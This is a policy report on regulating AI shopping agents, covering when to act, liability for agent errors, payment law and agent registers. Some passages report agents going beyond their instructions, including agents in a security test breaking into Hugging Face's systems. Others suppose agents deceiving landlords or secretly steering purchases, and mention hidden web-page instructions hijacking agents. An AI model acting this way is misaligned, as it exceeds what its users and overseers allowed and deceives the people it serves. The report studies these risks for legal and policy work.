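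*Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, an earlier CERRE report by Bostoen and Krämer (2025), describes two ways agent markets could close to competitors. The more immediate risk is that companies agents depend on will hold back independent agents in favour of their own. Later, a dominant agent could become a gatekeeper and steer demand towards favoured sellers. Muse's rapid rise makes the second risk look closer than it did in 2025. But a lead won in three months may not last, and nobody yet knows how hard it is for users to switch agents.

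The autumn of 2026 also showed how an early rule can soon stop covering most of the orders it was written for. Busch expected agents to buy from shops increasingly through commerce protocols rather than web pages, and proposed building consumer protection into the protocols. A rule that covered only protocols would have reached most agent orders in early September but only a small share by late November, because Muse uses ordinary web pages. Busch had anticipated some of this uncertainty and advised waiting to write protocol rules until it was clearer which standards would win. The case for acting now is stronger for basic questions, such as whether a contract made by an agent binds its user, because they arise however the agent places the order.

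### Two models that give opposite advice

Economists have modelled the choice between acting and waiting, and their advice depends heavily on how they think people learn about harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will prove harmful, but each year without harm makes people more confident that it won't. If it does prove harmful, the damage grows with its capabilities, and some sectors that have switched can't switch back.

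In one numerical example, the chance that a new technology proves harmful starts at 20%, and any harm takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without harm, the estimated chance falls to about 8%. The best policy lets the sectors with the least potential for damage switch to the new technology first, and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

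In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a few years' delay loses little when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future. The published version (2024) limits this result to cases where damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Private firms in the model switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage.

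Delay is attractive in the model because people learn about the harm at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Waiting therefore reduces output somewhat but doesn't slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity, and accept that in practice early use might help people learn.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm comes to light only through real use, and that the chance of discovering it equals the rate of adoption. If AI is harmful and adoption is at 50%, there is a 50% chance of finding out in the first period.

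Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a period but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 40 a period. If the chance of harm is 35%, the expected damage is 14, so full use for one period means an expected loss of 4. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. In the second period the government can stop if it is and continue if it isn't, which is worth 0.65 × 10 = 6.5. Without discounting, full use is therefore worth 6.5 − 4 = 2.5 over the two periods, despite the expected loss in the first.

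That result holds only if the government can reverse adoption. If it can't, Gans finds that learning should make an optimistic government more cautious, while a pessimistic one may still allow a little use to learn.

Both kinds of learning apply to shopping agents. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into overspending, but not how sellers will set prices once half their customers use the same agent. Gans similarly argues that laboratory tests can identify direct effects but miss those that arise as people change their behaviour.

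Some effects are also easier to reverse than others. A traveller who is unhappy with Muse can book the next flight by hand, but can't bring back a comparison site that closed because its customers had moved to agents. The 40 years in Acemoglu and Lensman's example don't apply to shopping, because the example is based on damage of one to five times a sector's entire output.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator who learns about a technology both from its use and from the passage of time. The regulator caps how far a firm may scale up the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The firm may go more slowly than the cap allows. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how much harm to others the firm is prepared to ignore. It is also the only such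 policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

A speed limit for agents could apply to a provider's number of users or to the total its agents spend each month. Its effect would depend on when it began. A limit introduced in 2027 would hold back Muse's rivals as they tried to catch up. Furman warns about this kind of protection for established firms.

### Working out when to act

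A simple two-period example shows what the decision depends on. There is a 20% chance that agents cause serious harm, which costs 40 in each period without a rule. A rule costs 10 per period and prevents the harm. After the first period, everyone learns whether agents would cause the harm, even if a rule was in place.

If the government waits, the expected harm in the first period is 0.2 × 40 = 8. It then has a 20% chance of needing the rule in the second period, which adds 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the expected cost of waiting is 10. If it acts at once, it pays 10 for the rule in the first period and keeps the rule only if the harm is real, which again adds 2. The expected cost of acting is 12, so the government should wait, even though the harm would be four times the cost of the rule.

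If waiting also allows 20 of harm that a late rule can't undo, perhaps because good competitors have closed, the cost of waiting rises by 0.2 × 20 = 4, to 14. Acting early still costs 12, so it becomes the better choice. But if the government can't repeal an early rule, the rule costs 10 in each period, whatever the government learns. Acting early then costs 20, and waiting is better again.

Gans's assumption about learning also changes the answer. If the early rule keeps agents off the market and nobody can learn about them without using them, the government knows no more in the second period than it did in the first. The option with the smallest loss is then to drop the rule and accept an expected harm of 8, which brings the total loss from acting early to 18.

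| Situation | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late rule stops all further harm | 10 | 12 | Wait |
| A late rule leaves 20 of lasting harm | 14 | 12 | Act |
| Lasting harm, and the early rule can't be repealed | 14 | 20 | Wait |
| Lasting harm, and only use reveals the truth | 14 | 18 | Wait |

If the government can repeal the rule and will learn whether the harm is real even if it waits, it should act early when *p* × (*H* + *L*) > *c*. Here *p* is the chance of harm, *H* is the harm during the first period, *L* is the lasting harm and *c* is the cost of the rule for one period. The government should act once the chance of harm exceeds 25% if there is no lasting harm, or 16.7% if the lasting harm is 20.

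Busch's argument is mostly about lasting harm, because a market that a few firms have closed is hard to reopen. Furman's warning about protecting established firms is relevant to repeal, because firms that benefit from a rule will lobby to keep it. In the example with lasting harm, acting early is worthwhile only if the government is more than 75% likely to repeal a rule that proves unnecessary, and few legislatures could promise that.

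### What governments have done so far

The United States has mostly chosen to enforce existing law. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, accused Rytr of supplying an AI writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering services that generate reviews. In December 2025 the FTC, by then under new leadership, cancelled the settlement.

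The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains why the agency lifted its ban on Rytr's tool for writing reviews. The original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a fake review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew customers would use it to deceive people. The commissioners argued that, by the complaint's logic, the FTC could have condemned makers of pencils and typewriters. They also concluded that the ban put an undue burden on AI innovation.

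This reasoning would protect the provider of a disloyal shopping agent less, because an agent that secretly steers purchases harms its own user, whereas Rytr's customers might have deceived other people. The FTC can still act against practices that cause substantial injury consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. But it needs evidence of that injury, and people whose agents hid a better offer from them will rarely complain.

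Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said on 25 September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, an opinion column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He was open to new powers if existing law proves insufficient, but warned against listening only to established companies about what those powers should be. Earlier that month, he had questioned the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

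Ferguson insisted that companies are responsible for what their agents do, and compared an agent to a tool that follows instructions. Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised each task, what the agent had permission to do and which limits applied. If so, the prospect of enforcement after harm will lead companies to keep records in advance, much as a formal record-keeping rule would.

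Five days after Ferguson's remarks, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). An FTC official described the investigation as industry-wide (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The investigation had begun earlier in the year, and the FTC was expected to demand information within weeks (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026).

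In the months before the investigation, AI companies had disclosed that their agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked outside websites, so the investigation seems to be mainly about security rather than shopping. It is also an example of a permissive regime, since the agency is gathering facts about products people already use.

Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before the FTC's confirmation, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can enforce such commitments if companies break them. Voluntary commitments therefore have some legal force, but they cover only what the companies chose to promise.

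Congress may go further on the most advanced models. In September 2026 senators were drafting a bill that would require AI developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not yet published a text.

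Such a law could be protective on catastrophic risks and permissive on shopping agents. If it overrode state laws broadly, states could lose the power to restrict steering even though the new federal duty didn't cover steering. The FTC was also already putting pressure on state rules. Under a policy it proposed in July, developers that changed their models' outputs to comply with state laws could face legal trouble unless they clearly disclosed the changes, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026).

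The EU set conditions in advance with its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices began to apply in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The Act set August 2026 for most of the rest, including duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI and many of the requirements for "high-risk" systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Providers planning for those requirements have to keep track of the proposal as well as the original Act.

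The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks the Act clearly applies to agents, through its transparency duties and sometimes through its high-risk rules. An agent isn't high-risk just because it spends a user's money, but it generally is if it decides whether a customer is creditworthy. The Act also bans certain kinds of manipulation, though Busch notes that this ban is vague and that nobody has tested it on shopping agents. So the EU has regulated AI early but left much about shopping agents unsettled, and Busch wants the planned Digital Fairness Act to fill the most urgent gaps. Britain has relied on existing law, and its competition authority published research on agents in March, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026).

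### Making early rules easier to undo

An early rule is less risky if the government can easily drop it. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. Ordinary legislation can also help keep them open.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Established firms that benefit from an unnecessary rule then have to win a vote to keep it, whereas without the clause they only have to prevent a repeal. But lawmakers may also let a useful rule lapse. In the example with 20 of lasting harm, if the clause always removes an unnecessary rule, acting early remains better than waiting as long as the chance of losing a necessary rule is below one in three. The clause works better if the law also requires providers to report errors and losses before the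 vote, because otherwise lawmakers will have learned little by then.

With a trigger, lawmakers write the rule now, but it takes effect only when something measurable happens, such as agents placing 5% of online orders. This reduces the delay that made Europe's platform laws late. In the example, suppose the government discovers the harm halfway through the first period and a prepared rule takes effect at once. The harm during that period and the lasting harm both halve, and the expected cost of waiting falls from 14 to 9, including the cost of the rule from then on. An early rule costs 12, so the trigger leaves up to 3 to spend on monitoring.

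The measure has to be precise, however. A trigger of 5% of "AI sales" could already have been met if it counts every purchase that AI influenced, but might be years away if it counts only orders placed by agents. A trigger based on each provider's size would also give firms a reason to stay just below it, as French firms do at 50 employees. A market-wide trigger avoids this because a single small provider can do little to delay it.

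Tiered rules limit early regulation to the cases where mistakes would matter most. Busch suggests lighter rules where a person confirms each purchase and stricter design requirements where an agent buys on its own. The law could also require new confirmation above a certain price or for certain products. An agent might then reorder groceries freely but have to ask before buying insurance. If it asked too often, people would probably start approving requests without reading them, so the law should require confirmation only for purchases that are expensive or hard to cancel.

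Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting sectors with low potential for damage use the technology freely, while those with high potential must wait until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised trial. They show that, under their assumptions, some version of this policy always improves on no regulation. A single tax rate for all sectors can slow adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first, and the most dangerous may adopt first if their firms bear little of the damage.

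In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose that the regulator first decide whether to release an algorithm at once or test it in a sandbox, and then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model this achieves the best outcome for society, but taxes on harm don't, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect.

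How well this would work for agents depends on how much a small trial can reveal. In the example where harm is discovered only through use, waiting costs 14 and a full early rule costs 18. Suppose the government allows agents for a tenth of users in the first period and keeps the rule for everyone else. The rule then costs 9, and the expected harm to the trial users is 1.2. If the trial always reveals whether agents are harmful, the second period adds 2, for a total of 12.2, which is less than either alternative. But the trial is better than waiting only if it has at least a 70% chance of detecting real harm. In Gans's model, a trial of a tenth of users would detect it only 10% of the time.

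A sandbox trial of a few thousand people could easily test the quality of agents by measuring how often they book the wrong day or exceed a budget. Regulators would learn little from it about agents' effect on a market, such as how airlines change their fares when half their customers use agents.

The best-known evidence on sandboxes comes from British finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 and admitted firms in groups. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, a 2020 working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, relative to firms that did not enter, and became 50% more likely to raise any capital. The researchers attribute this partly to investors knowing more about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs and uncertainty.

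This suggests that supervision can help young firms, which matters because there is evidence that fixed compliance costs shut some of them out. But the authority chose which firms to admit, so some of them might have attracted investors anyway. Fundraising also measures investors' confidence rather than customers' safety. A sandbox for shopping agents would be more informative if its regulator also published what users paid, how often the agents made mistakes and who covered the losses.

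## Deciding who pays when an agent causes a loss

If an agent books the wrong ticket, someone loses money whether or not the government has regulated agents. Until a legislature acts, courts and banks have to settle the dispute under laws that mostly predate shopping agents. They must decide whether the contract is binding, whose act the booking was, who should bear the loss, and whether that party can pay.

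### Contracts that no person has read

If a traveller asks Muse for a Friday flight to Denver and it books a Saturday one, in most of the United States the contract isn't void just because nobody on either side read it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and it binds users to what the program agrees to. Under Minnesota's version, in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or what terms they had reached.

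This rule often helps the traveller, because the airline can't cancel a cheap fare on the grounds that no employee approved it. The Act applies only if both sides agreed to deal electronically, but courts can infer that agreement from how the two sides behaved.

The drafters thought of an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, so they held its user responsible for the results. They also foresaw that software might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

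The Act treats an order as a person's own act if it came from that person's electronic agent. One of the drafters' examples is a computer that orders goods when stock reaches a set level. In that example, the same business sets up and uses the computer. With Muse, the traveller gives the instruction, but Meta builds and runs the software. The airline can still treat the traveller as its customer. Any claim the traveller has against Meta for the wrong ticket is separate, and depends on Meta's terms and the general law of negligence.

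The Act's special rule on mistakes doesn't help the traveller either, because it covers only human errors made in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. Under that rule, someone who types the wrong date into an airline's automated booking page can cancel if the page gave no chance to catch the error. They must tell the airline promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning what they bought, and not have benefited from it. The airline can't use its terms to remove this right, but it can prevent the right from arising by adding a confirmation screen. If Muse picks the wrong date, the error is the software's, so the general law of mistake applies instead. That law usually lets one side escape its own mistake only if the other side had reason to know about it. An airline might suspect a mistake if an agent ordered 1,000 seats for one passenger, but a single Saturday ticket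 looks normal.

### When a firm's own agent misleads a customer

The law is clearer when the agent belongs to the seller. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights. Air Canada then refused the claim because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after travel.

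Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The airline had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, which made it liable for negligent misrepresentation. It had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

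This well-known ruling settles little. In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline. An agent that books flights on other companies' websites is also harder to describe as part of its provider's own site.

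Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reaches the same result for a much wider range of conduct. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A firm that breaks consumer law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA advises firms to test their agents, have people check their decisions regularly and fix problems quickly.

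The law firm Cooley's *AI Agents and Consumer Law* takes this to mean that the business using the agent is responsible and the company that built the model isn't. The guidance does hold the business responsible, but it doesn't exempt developers. An agent provider can also be the business that deals with the consumer. One of the CMA's examples is a comparison service whose agent looks for the cheapest deals. Its results must match what the customer asked for, and the service must disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. A provider whose agent ignores the customer's date could therefore face action by the CMA, though a fine wouldn't refund the customer for the ticket.

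The comparison with employees works less well outside consumer law. An employer normally pays for an employee's wrongdoing only if the employee committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule is hard to apply to software, which has no legal duties to break. The CMA avoids the difficulty because British consumer law puts the duties on the business itself. The chair of the FTC takes a similar position in the United States.

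### Finding the cheapest way to prevent the loss

When a consumer's own agent gets a booking wrong, one way to decide who should pay is the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's proposal to put such losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost.

Suppose one in 200 of an agent's bookings is wrong, and each wrong booking wastes £600. The expected loss is £3 per booking. The provider can add a confirmation step that costs £1 per booking and prevents 80% of the errors, saving £2.40. The user could independently check each booking, which takes £5 worth of time and prevents 90% of the errors, saving £2.70. Only the provider's step saves more than it costs, so society does best if the provider adds it and the user doesn't check. The total cost is then £1.60 per booking, with £1 for the step and 60p for the remaining errors.

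| Rule | Does the provider add the step? | Cost to user | Cost to provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User bears the loss | No | £3.00 | £0 | £3.00 |
| Provider pays if negligent | Yes | £0.60 | £1.00 | £1.60 |
| Provider always pays (strict liability) | Yes | £0 | £1.60 | £1.60 |
| User and provider split the loss equally | Yes | £0.30 | £1.30 | £1.60 |

If users bear the loss, the provider has no direct reason to spend the £1. Users would be willing to pay £1 more for an agent with the confirmation step, so a competitive market could produce the same result without a liability rule. This would work only if users could tell which agents have the step.

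Under a negligence rule, the provider pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes assess this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if it omitted a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Here, the step costs £1 and prevents £2.40 of expected harm, so a provider that omitted it would be negligent. The rule is hard for a traveller with a £600 claim to use, because the traveller has to prove what a reasonable provider would have done and the provider holds nearly all the evidence.

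Strict liability removes that problem, because the traveller has to prove only that the agent made the mistake. The provider also pays for the remaining errors, so it has a reason to look for better safeguards that courts have not considered. But strict liability invites false claims. If one traveller in 200 changed their plans and blamed the agent, the provider's payouts would rise from 60p per booking to £3.60. The provider would need a reliable record of what each user asked for, and users would need access to it so that the provider could not use it selectively.

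If the loss is split, the provider will still add the step as long as its share is big enough. The step saves £2.40 in total and costs £1, so the provider must bear more than about 42% of the loss for adding it to be worthwhile. The same threshold applies to the share of affected travellers who claim. Even under strict liability, if only a third of travellers with wrong tickets pursued the provider, the step would save it 80p, which is less than the £1 cost, so it wouldn't add it. Making refunds easy to claim can therefore matter as much as the formal liability rule.

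The case for placing the loss on the provider depends on the costs assumed. If the user could check the booking for 50p, that check on its own would bring the total cost down to 80p, half the total when relying on the provider's step. The loss should then fall on users who don't check. The user's check is plausibly the cheaper option where only the user knows what matters, such as the date of a cousin's wedding. Users have little reason to check if the provider must refund every error, so strict liability would need an exception for users who ignored a clear warning.

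With the same error rate and costs, the provider's step costs more than it saves on bookings under £250. Above roughly £5,600, the user's £5 check is worth adding to the provider's step, if the two catch errors independently. Shared liability then makes more sense, because it gives both sides a reason to be careful. The provider's step would also no longer cover its cost if so many people approved bookings without reading them that it prevented less than a third of errors.

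Providers may try to avoid any of these rules through their terms of service. A pending U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2937* (2025), would create separate liability for AI developers and deployers, and would limit how far contracts can exclude that liability. Without such a limit, providers could require users to waive strict liability even if a legislature had imposed it.

### What banks and card companies have to refund

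Travellers who can't get their money back from the provider may turn to their bank. But payment law mainly protects people from payments they didn't authorise, and these travellers did authorise the agent to buy something.

In the United States, the $50 cap on credit card losses applies when someone uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. The rules for debit cards and bank transfers are harsher on people who delegate. If a consumer gives a card to a relative who then spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission. These rules refer to a "person", which an AI agent isn't. But if a court treated the agent as the user's tool, the payment would be the user's own, and the user would still bear the loss.

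Under British and EU law, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way they had agreed with their bank or payment company. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear the first £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU, and more if they were grossly negligent. A traveller who approved a request showing the airline and the price has consented to the payment, even if they did not notice the date. The case is harder when an agent has standing permission to buy "a Friday flight under £600" and buys a Saturday one. The traveller can argue that the permission did not cover that flight. The bank can reply that it agreed to process payments up to £600 and had no way of checking the day.

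Both systems offer some protection for payments that the customer did authorise. A customer who agreed to let a business charge their card without knowing the exact amount can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the charge is unreasonably high. That might help with a hotel that adds unexpected fees, but not with a wrong date. British credit card companies also share liability when a seller breaks its contract or misrepresents the item, if the price is above £100 and up to £30,000. American cardholders can dispute charges for goods that didn't arrive as agreed. Neither of these rules helps in the wrong-day case, because the airline supplied exactly what the agent ordered.

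Cancellation rights prevent a few of these losses. British and EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but not a flight or a hotel room for a fixed date. In the United States, airlines must offer customers who book directly at least a week before departure either 24 hours to cancel for a full refund or a free 24-hour hold on the fare. A prompt, readable receipt is therefore valuable, because a traveller who spots Muse's mistake the same evening may get a full refund.

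If a fraudster takes control of the agent, for instance through instructions hidden on a web page, the argument that the payment was unauthorised is much stronger, because the traveller never chose to delegate anything to the fraudster. But the agent used real credentials that the traveller had given it, and courts have not settled how much that matters. A legislature could remove the doubt by stating that a payment outside the user's recorded instructions is unauthorised. Banks would then have to refund more payments, and they would probably demand that agent providers reimburse them.

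### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers were already strictly liable for defective products, and the new version makes clear that software, including AI used over the internet, counts as a product. Victims must still show that the product was defective and caused their loss, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

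The Directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, as long as the victim shows that a defect is likely. A company can also be liable for defects that its software updates introduce.

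The Directive doesn't cover a wrong ticket, however, because it compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they didn't use for work, but not for purely financial losses. If a defective agent deletes a family's photographs while tidying an account, the family may have a claim. They may also have one if it orders the wrong part for a boiler and the house burns down, though the provider would argue that the installer caused the fire. Contract law and each member state's negligence law still govern the £600 booking.

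The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped with such claims. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed in some cases that the fault caused what the AI system did, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Because the directive built on national fault rules, it could have covered financial losses wherever national law already compensated them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. This leaves the EU without a common liability rule for financial loss, the harm that shopping agents are most likely to cause, since its strict liability rules cover only the harms they are least likely to cause.

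### Laws that depend on what someone intended

Some laws apply only if a person meant to do wrong, and when an AI agent causes a loss, there may be no such person. The problem came to public attention after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

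Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports of the incident would read like a confession in a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he wouldn't turn to a charge under the current law.

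The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees, arguing that after several such incidents, companies can no longer claim not to know what their agents can do. That is a good argument that a company was careless, and perhaps reckless, but a weaker one that it intended a particular break-in. A haulage firm that knows some of its lorries will crash doesn't intend any particular crash.

The same gap can appear in ordinary bargaining. Suppose an agent falsely tells a landlord that its user has a cheaper offer elsewhere. Fraud generally requires that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and the user may not know that the agent said it. The landlord might still have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, because that claim depends on care rather than intent. The gap is therefore wider in criminal law than in civil law.

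Legislators can close this gap by changing what a prosecutor or claimant has to prove. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced an AI Agent Accountability Act that would do this for hacking. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. The developer's test amounts to negligence, which is a common basis for compensation but a low threshold for a crime.

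Ohm's own proposals rely more on civil claims. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue AI companies under the federal hacking law and making developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Existing law may also cover more than the federal hacking law suggests. Liu reports that Ohm pointed to state claims for negligence and defective products, and that an advocacy group has already sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access rather than money. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

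California has also barred the argument Air Canada tried. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care.

### When the provider can't afford to pay

Liability gives a provider less reason to prevent a loss that it could not afford to pay for. Suppose a small provider has £1 million in assets, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update will misbook 20,000 trips at £600 each. The expected loss is 1% of £12 million, or £120,000 a year. But the provider can lose at most its £1 million, so its own expected loss is only £10,000 a year. It will not spend £50,000 on a safeguard that would remove the risk, and if the update fails, travellers will recover about 8% of their money.

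Compulsory insurance can fix both problems. An insurer covering the full £12 million would charge a provider at least £120,000 a year without the safeguard and much less with it, so the £50,000 would be worth spending. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is installed and works. Insurers also depend on claims being mostly independent. If many providers build their agents on the same underlying model, one fault could produce claims under all their policies, and insurers might then cap their cover or refuse it. New providers with no claims record would probably pay the most, which would add to the fixed costs that already make rules harder on small firms.

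The insurance requirement matters much less for a company like Meta, which could pay £12 million out of its own funds. A sensible rule would let providers show that they have enough assets instead of buying insurance. The required amount should rise with the number of bookings an agent handles, because the largest possible loss rises too.

ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives. One gives companies immunity in return for precautions such as outside audits and disclosure. This encourages companies to be open about failures, but the traveller still has a useless ticket. The other is a no-fault fund that compensates victims quickly, without proof of who was to blame. A fund solves the problem of providers too poor to pay damages, but it can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose 50 providers of equal size pay the same levy on each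 booking. A provider that spends £1 on the confirmation step saves the fund £2.40, but its own levy bill falls by only a fiftieth of that, about 5p. To preserve the incentive, the levy would have to reflect each provider's own record, as a good insurance premium does.

### Whether an agent should be able to owe money itself

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses an agent that might one day be given $100,000 and told to make $1 million by selling goods online. It would spend months signing supply contracts, hiring people and setting prices. A supplier that isn't paid may not know who gave the agent its instructions. Strict liability for users or developers doesn't help a supplier that can't find them, so Hadfield wants agents to be registered.

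Hadfield also thinks there is a reasonable chance that markets will need agents to have legal personhood, which would let them own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in their own name. Companies already have legal personhood for similar reasons. A supplier can sue a company without tracing all its shareholders, and shareholders don't have to answer for decisions they couldn't have foreseen. If it is unreasonable to hold people liable for an agent's decisions when they were only remotely involved, the most practical claim may be against the agent's own assets.

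Personhood could, however, shield the people behind the agent from liability. A provider could give each agent £1,000, let it make thousands of bookings and keep the profits. If an agent misbooked 100 trips and travellers claimed £60,000, they could recover at most £1,000 from it. The agent couldn't feel the loss of its money or go to prison, so the threat of a lawsuit would influence it only if someone had designed it to respond to such threats. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts raised similar objections to the idea in an open letter the following year. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC's chair has criticised even human-like language about agents as a way for companies to escape liability.

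Hadfield accepts that personhood would require agents to hold assets or insurance, and suggests that the law could also regulate their relationship with users and developers. Courts can sometimes make shareholders pay if the shareholders have abused a company's separate status, and a law on agents could include a similar power. With enough compulsory cover, the traveller would be paid whether the policy was in the agent's name or the provider's. But the provider is the company that can redesign the agent, and it has a direct reason to do so only if the policy is in its own name and the premium rises after each claim. Personhood therefore adds little for shopping agents like Muse, whose provider is a large, easily identified company. It would be more useful where an agent runs for a long time on its own and nobody can find its user.

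## Identifying, registering and certifying agents

Liability rules help people only if they can find whoever owes them money. A traveller who uses Muse knows that Meta runs it, but a warehouse owner who rents space to an agent and deals with it only by email may know nothing about it except its email address. A public register could solve that problem. Governments could also use it to exclude agents that break the law, though there is a risk that established companies could use it to keep out competitors.

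### The case for a public register

Hadfield points out that strangers trade partly because courts enforce contracts. But a court can help an unpaid supplier only if the supplier can name the other party and deliver legal papers to it. Companies, like AI agents, are artificial actors, and the law solved this problem for them long ago. A company doing business in a US state must register there and name someone who accepts legal papers.

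The United States has no register of AI agents, though China registers algorithms and chatbots. The lack of a register hardly mattered in mid-2025, when users still had to enter their own names and card details for each purchase. Hadfield expects it to matter once agents trade for days without a person watching.

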